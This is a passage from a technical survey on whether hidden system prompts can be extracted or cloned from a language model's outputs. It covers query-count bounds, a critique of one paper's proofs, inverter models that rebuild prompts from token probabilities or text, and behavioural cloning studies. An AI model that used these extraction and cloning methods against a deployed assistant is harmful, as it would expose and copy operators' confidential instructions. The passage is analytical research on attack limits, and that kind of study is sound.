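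Some applications change the query. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) studies retrieval systems, which look up documents for each request and may rewrite, split or expand the user's message before they search. The copier chooses what to type but doesn't know what the search program received.

### Random replies

A classifier in the extraction experiment returns the same label whenever it gets the same input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also considered a server that sometimes lies. If each answer is wrong with a probability of at most ρ, and ρ is below one half, a copier can repeat each query and take the most common answer. An attack that needs q queries and fails with probability δ then needs at most

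8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries, and fails with a probability of at most 2δ. For 20 queries, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,500.

This result fits the refund limit, if the assistant misapplies it one time in ten, but not the rule about the shop's own brand, because no single reply is the right one. For a language model, randomness is part of the behaviour to copy as well as an obstacle to copying it. The own-brand rule might raise the share of own-brand suggestions from 50% to 60%. The copier has to estimate that share, and reliably telling 60% from 50% takes about 200 recommendations.

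The copier may not know how the software draws its tokens either. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* that many services discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share. From four sets of replies, they estimated that ChatGPT's share was between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but they had no way to check this.

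The proof that the true prompt has the lowest penalty assumes that the software draws from all tokens with their original probabilities. Discarding tokens breaks this assumption. Repeating a question can also fail to provide more information, because a service might store its first reply and return it each time.

### A target that changes

Companies update their services and may show different versions to different users at the same time. A prompt that contains the date also changes daily, even if nobody edits it. Ippolito and colleagues collected some of their ChatGPT results from the 15 December 2022 release and others from the 9 January 2023 release, and could not rule out that the settings had changed in between. *AdaptPrint* assumes that the model stays the same during a short series of queries, which is reasonable for a few queries but less so for thousands.

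Retrieval causes a deeper problem because it makes the hidden text depend on the question. A customer who asks about frying pans and one who asks about refunds get answers based on different documents. The copier now has to recover a prompt, a collection of documents and the program that picks passages from them, rather than a single text p. Some applications also use different prompts for different steps of a task.

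The function f hides even more. Li and colleagues tested an existing attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, with average length rising from about 100 tokens at the lowest level to more than 4,000 at the highest. The attack recovered prompts less accurately at each higher level. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls, leaving only the final answer. The decline across levels doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the fourth level added defences and the fifth used real prompts instead of synthetic ones.

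The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, supports the second finding. It implies that processing a reply cannot add information about the prompt unless the processing itself depends on the prompt. Showing users less of the model's output therefore either reduces what they learn from each reply or leaves it unchanged.

### The measure of error

A prompt has no single natural measure of error. Researchers often compare texts with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is reported on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

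Li and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to score a copied prompt by its similar wording. Their original instruction told an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. A version that told the agent to refuse all three tasks scored 84 out of 100 because most of the words were the same, while a faithful restatement in a different format scored 27. A measure based on behaviour would have ranked the restatement higher. Anyone who proves a bound on copying prompts must therefore state which measure it uses, and a bound for one measure may imply nothing about another.

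The theorem by Golowich and colleagues comes closest to covering a hidden prompt, because a model with a prompt in front of it still defines a probability distribution over sequences. If the service met the theorem's conditions, their algorithm could produce a program that generates similar text but contains no prompt. The algorithm would not use the copier's knowledge of M, which is what makes a prompt look easy to copy.

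*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) proves a bound for users who see only text, but the bound concerns the width of the model's internal layers, not the prompt. The proof also assumes the model is equally likely to output any token in its vocabulary.

### Counting the bits in each reply

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) take a more general approach that does not depend on the model's structure. They ask how much information an attacker needs and how much each reply supplies. They measure this as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity, such as a reply, reveals about another, such as the prompt. For example, a reply that rules out half of a set of equally likely prompts reveals one bit, and one that rules out three quarters reveals two.

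Suppose there are K equally likely prompts, so that the copier starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty. After N replies, the copier names one prompt and wants to be wrong with a probability of at most ε. (In the extraction experiment, ε was the error of the copy. Here it is the chance of naming the wrong prompt.)

Some uncertainty may remain after the guess. Saying whether the guess is right takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability at most ε, identifying the true prompt takes at most another log₂ K bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K bits. This is Fano's inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains it in the same way.

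The replies must have supplied the rest, which is at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. If each reply supplies at most I bits, N replies supply at most N × I. Dividing by I gives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

Two invented cases illustrate this limit for a copier who accepts a 10% chance of failure. In the first, a prompt is about 500 tokens long and each token adds four bits of uncertainty, for a total of about 2,000 bits. If each reply reveals 20 bits, copying the exact wording takes at least (0.9 × 2,000 − 1) / 20 = 89.95 replies, which rounds up to 90. In the second, a behaviour consists of fifteen yes-or-no choices with 15 bits of uncertainty in total. If each reply reveals one bit, copying the behaviour takes at least (0.9 × 15 − 1) / 1 = 12.5 replies, which rounds up to 13.

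Both cases could describe the same prompt. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for approximate recovery that divides K by the largest number of candidates that count as close enough to a single guess. If 2¹⁹⁸⁵ wordings produce each behaviour, someone copying only the behaviour needs to learn only 15 of the 2,000 bits. At one bit per reply, recovering the wording takes at least 1,799 replies, and recovering the behaviour takes at least 13.

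These are minimums, and they may not be achievable. Real prompts are also not equally likely. Someone who has read a hundred prompts for shop assistants can guess much of the next one, so the starting uncertainty is below log₂ K and the minimum may be lower.

The hardest part is finding a value for I. A reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry almost 5,000 bits. If the model recites its 2,000-bit prompt, one reply is enough, which is also the minimum the formula gives. The company can rely on the bound to protect a prompt only if it has some other reason to believe that each reply reveals little.

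I also has to cover the most revealing reply at any stage of the attack. For example, an assistant might recite a 1,000-bit returns policy to anyone who quotes a secret staff code, which has 1,000 possible values, and might reveal that code in reply to another question. At the start, guessing the code reveals about one bit on average, because the guess will almost certainly be wrong. Asking for the code reveals about ten bits, and no other question would reveal more at that stage. Yet a copier who asks for the code and then uses it gains about 1,010 bits from two replies.

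Kaneko and Baldwin's general theorem allows the attacker to adapt each query to earlier replies, but it measures I by what a query reveals at the start. It therefore does not account for a problem that Scarlett and Cevher warn about, which is that candidates that were equally likely at first may no longer be so once earlier answers have influenced the choice of query. For the version with K candidates, Kaneko and Baldwin avoid the problem by assuming that, once the prompt is fixed, the replies are independent of each other and follow the same probabilities. This assumption fits an attacker who keeps drawing questions from a fixed list, but not one who learns from the replies and asks sharper questions.

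### The simpler formula and its problems

The paper's headline result is a simpler bound, which Kaneko and Baldwin apply to targets of every kind:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

The formula fails in a simple case. Suppose a copier wants to know whether the shop's prompt mentions the shop's own brand, and both answers are equally likely. One question settles this without error, and the reply reveals one bit. But with ε = 0.001, the formula requires ten replies, and the number grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

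The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from the fact that the replies must supply information equal to the original uncertainty minus whatever uncertainty remains at the end, and they argue that less than log₂(1/ε) bits remain. Even if that is true, it shows only that N × I is at least the original uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε), but they conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε).

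Scarlett and Cevher give the correct version for two equally likely answers:

N × I ≥ 1 − H₂(ε),

where H₂(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. For ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 0.99, so one noiseless reply is enough. A factor of log(1/ε) does belong in the count when every answer is noisy, because each repetition then reduces the chance of error by a roughly constant factor.

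For long prompts, the simpler formula has the opposite fault. Kaneko and Baldwin derive it from the version with K candidates by replacing (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 with log₂(1/ε), which is smaller when K is large. This step is valid, but it removes the prompt's length from the formula. For the 2,000-bit prompt at 20 bits per reply, the result is log₂(10) / 20, or about 0.17, which rounds up to one reply. The minimum was 90 replies before the replacement, and it would still be one after it for a prompt a hundred times as long.

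Kaneko and Baldwin describe their bound as tight, meaning that some attack succeeds with about as many queries as the bound requires. Their main proof of this covers only a target with two equally likely values. In that proof, the attacker keeps a running total of the evidence for each value and stops when one is far enough ahead.

In an appendix, they sketch an extension to K candidates in which the average number of queries is at most log₂(1/ε) / I plus a term proportional to log K. This bound cannot be right when replies reveal very little. For the 2,000-bit prompt at I = 0.0001 bits per reply, their lower bound is almost 18 million replies, while the sketched upper bound is about 33,000 plus a fixed multiple of 2,000. As I shrinks further, the lower bound exceeds the upper one whatever that multiple is. So there is no proof that a copier could recover the 2,000-bit prompt in close to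 90 replies.

### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin also counted queries in practice. They tested seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They studied attacks meant to make a model disclose its system prompt, produce harmful content (a jailbreak), or reproduce articles that the researchers had trained it to forget.

The researchers drew 1,000 system prompts from a public data set for testing and wrote 20 requests for disclosure. Some attacks only paraphrased these requests, while others adapted each new request to the previous reply. An attack succeeded if the recovered text reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.80 against the true prompt, and the researchers stopped each attack after 2,000 queries. The reversed calendar instruction, which scored 84 out of 100, would have counted as a success and the faithful restatement as a failure.

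The researchers varied how much of the output the attacker could see. With the answer text alone, a successful attack took roughly a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

These counts pool the three kinds of attack, so they are not estimates of what it takes to obtain a hidden prompt. It is also unclear how many models the researchers tried to extract hidden prompts from. They describe using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the jailbreak tests, but they report results for all seven models on all three tasks.

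To test the theory, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per reply, both on logarithmic scales. If queries are inversely proportional to bits, the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1. The table shows each model's slope, averaged over the three kinds of attack.

| Model | Attacks that adapted | Attacks that only paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.32 |
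| OLMo 2, 13 billion | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

For the attacks that adapted, the slopes are very close to −1. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none differs significantly from −1, although their own table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such value is unsurprising in 21 tests, three for each of seven models. But the slopes cannot show that the simpler formula is correct, because the version with K candidates also divides by I and so predicts the same slope.

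A more serious problem is that the theory depends on how much information a reply reveals about the prompt, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much it reveals about whether the attack succeeded. Success has only two values, so this quantity can never exceed one bit, even for a reply that recited a 2,000-bit prompt. Their advice to keep leakage below one bit per query therefore sets a limit that their measurements could not exceed.

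This choice alone could also produce some of the inverse relation. An attack with a 1% success rate needs 100 tries on average, and the outcome of each try carries at most 0.08 bits. At a 10% success rate, it needs 10 tries on average, and the maximum rises to 0.47 bits. More bits go with fewer queries because both depend on the success rate. Attackers who saw logits or reasoning did succeed sooner, but the experiment does not show how many bits of a prompt an ordinary reply reveals, because the attackers used every query to seek disclosure of the prompt rather than to infer it.

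### Does a lower temperature reveal less?

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested whether less random replies leak less. They lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, in separate tests, the nucleus-sampling share from 0.95 to 0.5. They regarded the lowest settings as stress tests outside the normal range for commercial services. Averaged over the seven models, less random output came with fewer measured bits per reply and more queries per attack. They describe the increase in queries as exponential, but the inverse relation they report implies only that halving the bits doubles the queries.

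In theory, lowering the temperature can make inference easier or harder. Suppose a copier is trying to tell which of two equally likely prompts is in use from one word of a reply, which is always "hello" or "welcome". At a temperature of 1, the model writes "hello" 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% under the other, so a single reply reveals about 0.03 bits. At a temperature of 0.3, the shares move to about 79% and 21%, and the reply reveals about 0.27 bits. Near zero, the model almost always writes the word each prompt favors, so one reply is usually enough to identify the prompt.

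Now suppose the shares at a temperature of 1 are 60% and 80%. At a temperature near zero, the model writes "hello" under both prompts, so seeing that word doesn't help identify which one the company used.

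## Can the exact wording be recovered from ordinary outputs?

Researchers have recovered many short user prompts word for word from a model's outputs, but almost no system prompts. One of the strongest recent methods recovered 2 of 500 system prompts exactly, and those 500 were easier to recover than real ones because a language model had written them all to the same pattern.

Most prompt inversion experiments have the same design. The researchers run a large collection of prompts through the target model and record the outputs. They use these pairs to train a second model, called an inverter, to predict a prompt from its outputs. Then they test the inverter on prompts it was not trained on. Anyone who uses this method must be able to run the target model, or a closely related model, on thousands of prompts of their own.

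In most of these tests, the hidden text is a message that a user typed, with no system prompt before it. Someone who finds a published reply, for instance, may want to know the prompt that produced it. This is easier than recovering a system prompt because the reply answers the hidden text directly, whereas most of what a shop's AI assistant writes is about the customer's question.

### Scoring a recovered prompt

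The strictest score is exact match, the share of prompts that the inverter reproduces exactly. Two other scores give credit for partial success. Token F1 ignores word order and combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the true prompt with the share of the true prompt's tokens that the inverter found. BLEU, from machine translation research, counts shared runs of one to four words and penalises texts that are too short. Both are usually reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

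Suppose the hidden text is "Approve refunds of up to $50 yourself", and count each word as a token.

| Recovered text | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Approve refunds of up to $500 yourself | 86 | 64 |
| Grant refunds yourself if they are $50 or less | 38 | 0 |

Like ROUGE-L, both scores favour the text with the wrong limit over the one with the right rule.

Cosine similarity is meant to compare the meaning of two texts rather than their wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100.

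A high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a prompt was recovered accurately, because poor guesses also score well. In *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 guessed prompts from a few examples. None of its guesses was exactly right and their average BLEU score was 3, yet their average cosine similarity was 75. Scores also depend on the embedding model. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) scored one set of recovered prompts with two OpenAI embedding models and got 90.1 with the first and 71.2 with the second. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) omits cosine similarity because its values tend to be too high to separate good methods from bad ones.

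### Recovery from token probabilities

Morris and colleagues posed the problem in 2023. Their inverter used the probabilities of every possible next token after the hidden prompt. They targeted the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the inverter received 32,000 probabilities for each prompt.

Most of those probabilities are tiny and belong to tokens the model would almost never choose, but they still contain information about the prompt. The researchers took 100 texts from Wikipedia and replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym. Even much later in the text, the next-token probabilities differed slightly from those for the original.

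The researchers trained the inverter, a Google T5 model with 222 million parameters, on about 2.3 million prompts of up to 64 tokens. It exactly recovered 23.4% of unseen prompts from the same collection when tested on Llama 2's chat version. For comparison, the researchers told the chat version not to reveal its prompt and then tried 20 written requests for disclosure, none of which produced an exact copy.

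The inverter did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, recovering 8.2% of a set of coding prompts and 6.6% of a set of conversation openers. It also tended to get names wrong. One hidden prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter returned a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. An error like that in the shop's prompt would keep the sentence about refunds but change the amount.

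The method needs no access to weights, but the inverter recovered prompts poorly until it had nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities. Services that return any probabilities usually return only the top few. Some also let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, so they can work out the missing probabilities one at a time. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) reports that this can take hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

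Nazir and colleagues reduced the number of probabilities an attacker needs to collect. A model calculates its probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, its final internal state. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens but an internal state of only about 4,600 numbers, by an outside estimate. About 4,600 well-chosen probabilities therefore contain as much information as the full set. This let the researchers give their inverter the probabilities at up to 64 successive points in the reply instead of one.

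Exact recovery from Llama 2's chat version rose to 51.1%, and to 60.5% on the coding prompts, but was 13.0% on the conversation openers. A shorter run on the newer Llama 3 recovered only 32.6% of the prompts from the main collection, perhaps because Meta had trained that model more thoroughly to follow instructions and behave safely.

Later points in the reply help the inverter because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, it could recover "afraid" only once the reply had reached "fear", a clue that anyone reading the reply could have seen without any probabilities.

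These inverters are also less accurate on models other than the one they were built for. One built for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had a token F1 of 84.2 on that model, but 47.4 on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 37.7 on a model from another company, Mistral.

### Recovery from text alone

Morris and colleagues advised providers, among other things, to return only text. Their own attempt to recover prompts from text had largely failed. An inverter given one reply per prompt recovered no prompts exactly, although its guesses had a cosine similarity of 90.2 to the originals.

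A year later, Zhang and colleagues trained T5 to recover a prompt from 64 replies, without using the target model's weights or probabilities. They sampled the replies at a temperature of 1.5 to make them vary. Training used 30,000 prompts, and therefore 1.92 million replies. The inverter exactly recovered 21.1% of 1,000 unseen user prompts from Llama 2's chat version, close to the 23.4% that had required a full set of probabilities in 2023.

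Several replies are more useful than one because details that come from the prompt tend to recur across replies, which helps separate them from accidental ones. Li and Klabjan use a method that requires no training. A language model proposes prompts based on the replies, and the researchers run these prompts, then keep and refine those that produce the most similar replies. In one example, the model was given a single reply about start-up ideas and proposed a prompt that mentioned customer service and cybersecurity, which were in the reply only by chance. Given five replies, it left those details out and captured more of the prompt's actual content.

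The inverter that Zhang and colleagues trained gained little from more than about 64 replies. Using 256 raised its BLEU score only from 56.8 to 57.7. This limit may come from the inverter, which was trained on sets of 64, rather than from the replies.

The inverter also did poorly on unfamiliar material. On two other collections of user prompts, it recovered almost no prompts exactly, and its BLEU scores were 2.5 and 4.4. The cosine similarities for the same guesses were 84.2 and 83.3.

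Two more recent studies returned to recovering prompts from a single reply. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, from November 2025, uses the target model as part of the inverter. A trained component converts the reply into the kind of internal numbers that the target model works with, and the target model then writes the prompt, so the method needs the target's weights. Across eight collections of user prompts, with 500 test prompts from each, the method recovered 10.4% exactly using one reply from Llama 2's chat version, compared with 4.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. When the researchers attached the trained component to other models without retraining it, exact recovery fell to 6.8% for a larger Llama 2 and 0.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.

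The latest study, *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026), is named for previous-token prediction. Its inverter is a language model that predicts the previous token instead of the next one, so it can start from a reply and work backwards to the prompt. To make training text, the researchers started the target, a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and recorded what it wrote. They then adjusted the inverter on 400 real user prompts, each about 25 to 30 tokens long, and tested it on another 100. They needed the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but used no weights or probabilities.

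The inverter reached a BLEU score of 63.1 from one reply per prompt, compared with 40.6 for the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same prompts. It is unclear how many prompts it recovered exactly, because the paper reports an exact-match score of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6, which can't both be right under the paper's own definitions. A prompt that matches exactly has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than the percentage of exact matches. The "exact" score must therefore measure something other than whole-prompt matches.

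Many recoveries scored near-perfectly, and a smaller group scored poorly. Some failed completely, as when the original question asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors and the inverter produced one about a product that was "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier".

Suhail and colleagues also tested replies from Llama 2 instead of Qwen3. The BLEU score fell from 63 to 17, while cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the method would seem to work almost as well on Llama 2.

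Studies conflict on whether training a model for conversation makes its prompts harder to recover. With Llama 2, prompts were easier to recover from the base version, which has had no such training and often repeats its prompt. With Qwen3, they were easier to recover from the chat version. The studies used different models and different methods, so the results don't show which difference caused the reversal.

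### Recovery of system prompts

OpenAI's GPT Store offers customised versions of ChatGPT, many of which are little more than a system prompt written by an outside developer. Zhang and colleagues wanted to recover such prompts but knew of no large public collection to train on, so they gathered the names and descriptions of 26,000 apps from the store and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained an inverter on 25,000 of these prompts and tested it on the other 1,000. For each hidden prompt, the inverter received 64 short statements that GPT-3.5 had generated in answer to ordinary questions about what the assistant was and how people could use it.

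They also tested the inverter on 29 real prompts from the GPT Store and on a public collection of prompts that assign the model a role, such as a travel guide or an interviewer. Nazir and colleagues later used prompts from the same two sources, with Llama 2 as the target. None of the inverters in the table had extra training on the real prompts.

| Study | What the inverter saw | Hidden system prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
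|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 short replies | Written by GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 98.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 short replies | GPT Store | 6.4 | 37.6 | 89.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 short replies | Role prompts | 2.1 | 28.8 | 83.9 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 points | GPT Store | 10.8 | 34.1 | Not reported |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 points | Role prompts | 7.7 | 38.3 | Not reported |
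| *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* | 8 replies | Written by GPT-3.5 | 24.3 | 53.3 | 92.8 |

The last row is for the method that recovered 2 of 500 prompts. Its cosine similarity cannot be compared with the others because it was computed with a different embedding model.

Zhang and colleagues' inverter did far better on the artificial prompts than on the real ones. GPT-3.5 had written all the artificial prompts from one set of instructions, so they shared a structure and length that the inverter could learn in training, while real developers write in many styles. A BLEU score of 6.4 means the recovered texts shared very few phrases with the originals.

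The researchers cared more about meaning than wording, since a rough equivalent may be enough to clone an app. They asked GPT-4o whether each recovered prompt was likely to produce outputs similar to the original's, and it answered yes for 19 of the 29 GPT Store prompts (65.5%). GPT-4o only read each pair of prompts and did not run them.

Extra training on 50 role prompts had opposite effects on two measures of how well the inverter recovered a prompt's meaning. Cosine similarity for that collection rose from 83.9 to 92.0, but the share of recovered prompts that GPT-4o approved fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. The researchers attributed the fall to noise in GPT-4o's judgements, since it often rejected very similar prompts.

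Token probabilities helped surprisingly little with system prompts, although they had more than doubled the rate of exact recovery on user prompts. Nazir and colleagues' method, which uses these probabilities, reached a token F1 of 34.1 on the GPT Store prompts with Llama 2's chat version, compared with 32.2 for the text-only inverter, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suggested that chat models have learned in training not to reveal their system messages. The method's unfamiliarity with such prompts also seems to play a part, because additional training on only 50 role prompts raised its token F1 on that collection from 38.3 to 50.7.

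Prompt length is another reason for the low scores. If an inverter got each token right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would recover 47% of 25-token prompts exactly but only 0.2% of 200-token prompts. Long prompts also contain several instructions, and a single reply may reflect only one or two of them.

### What a high similarity can hide

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the artificial prompts and found that the inverter's output stayed at about 200 tokens. When the hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens, its reconstructions averaged 204 and lost much of the detail. The BLEU score was 14.0, down from 36.7 for prompts of the length the inverter was trained on. Cosine similarity fell only from 97.8 to 97.4, because an embedding mainly reflects what a text is about, and a summary has the same subject as the original.

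Matching the first two lines of the shop's prompt would probably be enough for a high similarity score. A recovered text that described a warm, concise assistant for a kitchenware shop could score well even if it omitted the refund limit, the preference for the shop's own brand and the pressure-cooker rule.

A rule that never affects the recorded replies can't be recovered from them except by guessing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user types "CHANGE". If no user typed that word, an inverter could recover only the historian instruction from the replies. They also warn that their method may not reproduce worked examples in a prompt.

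Some prompts restrict the replies so much that they reveal little about the prompt. Li and Klabjan tested one that told the model to use text characters to draw any object the user named, and to write nothing else. All five replies were the same drawing of a cat. From these, their method reconstructed the prompt as a request for a drawing of a cat, which describes that one exchange but misses the general instruction. The example came from a collection of role prompts, on which their method scored lowest.

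### Different prompts, different internal states

These failures don't contradict the theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, from October 2025. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In the theorem, the output is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, not the reply. This state is the list of numbers from which the model calculates its scores for the next token.

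The proof concerns the weights for which two different prompts would produce the same internal state. In a model with a single weight w, for example, one prompt might lead to the state 3w and another to w² + 2. These states are equal only if w is 1 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value.

Real models have billions of weights, but the same reasoning applies. Under the theorem's assumptions, the distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random point misses it with probability one. The paper rules out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that give them different states. It then proves that, with probability one, ordinary training doesn't move the weights onto the thin set. The number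 of possible prompts up to a given length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem assumes that the initial weights are random and that the network's components are smooth, which excludes the ReLUs of earlier sections. It also treats the model's numbers as infinitely precise, whereas computers round them. In practice, rounding seems to make little difference. The paper compared the internal states for about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no identical pair. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no matching states at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. The states of the most similar prompts also moved closer together as prompts became longer.

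Someone who has the model's weights and its internal states at every position can recover the prompt exactly. They try each token in the vocabulary as the first token until the state matches, then repeat this for each later position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 10-token prompt would require at most 320,000 trials, and a guided search needed only about 0.2% of them. The search exactly recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

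*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidate tokens the search considered. Both results matter to companies that store internal states or pass them between computers, because those states are as sensitive as the text.

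Ordinary users see only the reply. Two steps separate it from the internal state, and they lose very different amounts of information.

The first step turns the final state into token probabilities and can preserve all the information in that state. Nazir and colleagues proved that the full set of probabilities determines the state up to a fixed linear transformation, provided that the calculation discards none of the state's dimensions. Combined with the injectivity theorem, this means that a complete and perfectly precise set of probabilities would almost surely identify the prompt. It does not provide a fast way to find the prompt, because the token-by-token search needs the states at all positions, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* leaves efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

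The second step picks a token, which discards nearly all the information in the state. A choice among 32,000 tokens can convey at most 15 bits, while the state consists of thousands of numbers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* gives the example of the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to the answer "2". By the theorem, the two prompts almost surely put the model in different states, but somebody who sees only the "2" cannot tell which prompt produced it.

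At a temperature of 1, repeating the question would eventually distinguish the two prompts. But the theorem sets no minimum difference between the internal states they produce, so it doesn't determine how many replies that would take. Prompts that differ in wording but produce similar behavior could require millions.

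## Can the behaviour be copied without the wording?

If two prompts take millions of replies to tell apart, a competitor has no reason to care which one it has. Several research teams have therefore tried to build functional copies of hidden prompts instead of recovering the wording. These copies bring a model closer to the original's behaviour, but usually by less than the published percentages suggest, because a model with no hidden prompt already behaves much like the original.

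### Why hiding the text may not be enough

Customers value the shop's assistant for what it does, so any instruction that matters to them must eventually affect its replies. Anyone who can use the assistant can collect those replies. Many different prompts would produce much the same replies, and a copier needs to find only one of them. In 2025, *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, by Qian, Peng and colleagues, used this argument to challenge the assumption that hiding a prompt protects an application from imitation.

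There is good experimental evidence that different texts can produce the same behaviour. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way for owners to disguise their own prompts. With full access to Meta's Llama 3.1 and the original prompt, the researchers searched for strings of tokens that had the same effect. One instruction to use a pirate accent became near-gibberish, though the word "pirate" remained. On average, replies under the disguised prompts were as similar to replies under the original as those were to each other. However, these prompts were only about ten tokens long, and an outsider would not have the original prompt and often would not have the model's weights.

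The argument is weaker on whether a copier can learn everything that customers value. Customers as a group see all of it, but a copier sees only the replies to their own queries. The owner of a burst pressure cooker may value line 5 of the shop's prompt more than all the other lines, and a copier may never send a query that triggers it. Some of a service's value may also come from a private database or a program, which no prompt can replace. So the argument shows that keeping the text secret can fail to protect a service, but experiments are needed to measure how much of the behaviour a copier gets.

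### What 85% similarity means

Qian and colleagues collected 250 public system prompts and kept 170 after removing short, low-quality and non-English ones. The prompts they tested contained instructions not to reveal the text. They built each clone from replies to harmless questions, then had a language model suggest edits and kept the edits that made the clone's replies more similar to the original's.

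For the test, a language model wrote three queries for each prompt. The researchers used 282 queries that allowed some freedom in style or reasoning and drew different replies with and without the system prompt. They sampled three replies to each query from each version of the assistant and measured their cosine similarity to the original's replies. The table shows the median and the highest similarity among the pairs of replies, averaged over all queries.

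| Version | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT with no system prompt | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| First clone | 0.743 | 0.818 |
| Clone after refinement | 0.762 | 0.849 |

The "up to 85% semantic similarity" in the paper's abstract is the 0.849 in the last row. It describes the best-matching pair of replies for each query, so the median is a better guide to what a user would normally see. More importantly, the model with no system prompt scored 0.756 on the same measure, and anyone could reach that score without learning anything about the hidden prompt. The clone added 0.093 to that score, and 0.079 to the median. Qian and colleagues call the median gain a relative gain of about 8%, but it is eight percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms.

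The refined scores may also be slightly too high. Qian and colleagues mention only one set of test queries, and they seem to have used it both to refine the clones and to score them. The first clone was not refined on these queries, and its median was 0.060 above the baseline.

The choice of queries affects the baseline too. On three factual questions, the model with no prompt had median similarities of 0.89 to 0.90, and the clone did no better, with 0.87 to 0.89. A question about the capital of France gets much the same answer under any prompt. The researchers selected queries on which the prompt mattered, which made the test more informative about the prompt but less representative of what customers ask. On the full mix of messages that a real service receives, the clone and the model with no prompt would probably both score higher, with a smaller gap between them. The test also averaged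 fewer than two queries per prompt, so it was very unlikely to cover a rule that applies once in ten thousand messages.

### The original doesn't match itself perfectly

Qian and colleagues gave the original prompt a similarity score of 1 by definition. On that scale, the refined clone closed only 25% of the gap between the bare model and the original in median similarity, and 38% in highest similarity. But even a perfect copy would not score 1, because a model at ordinary temperatures gives different replies each time it runs. The right ceiling is the original's similarity to itself, measured between separate sets of replies.

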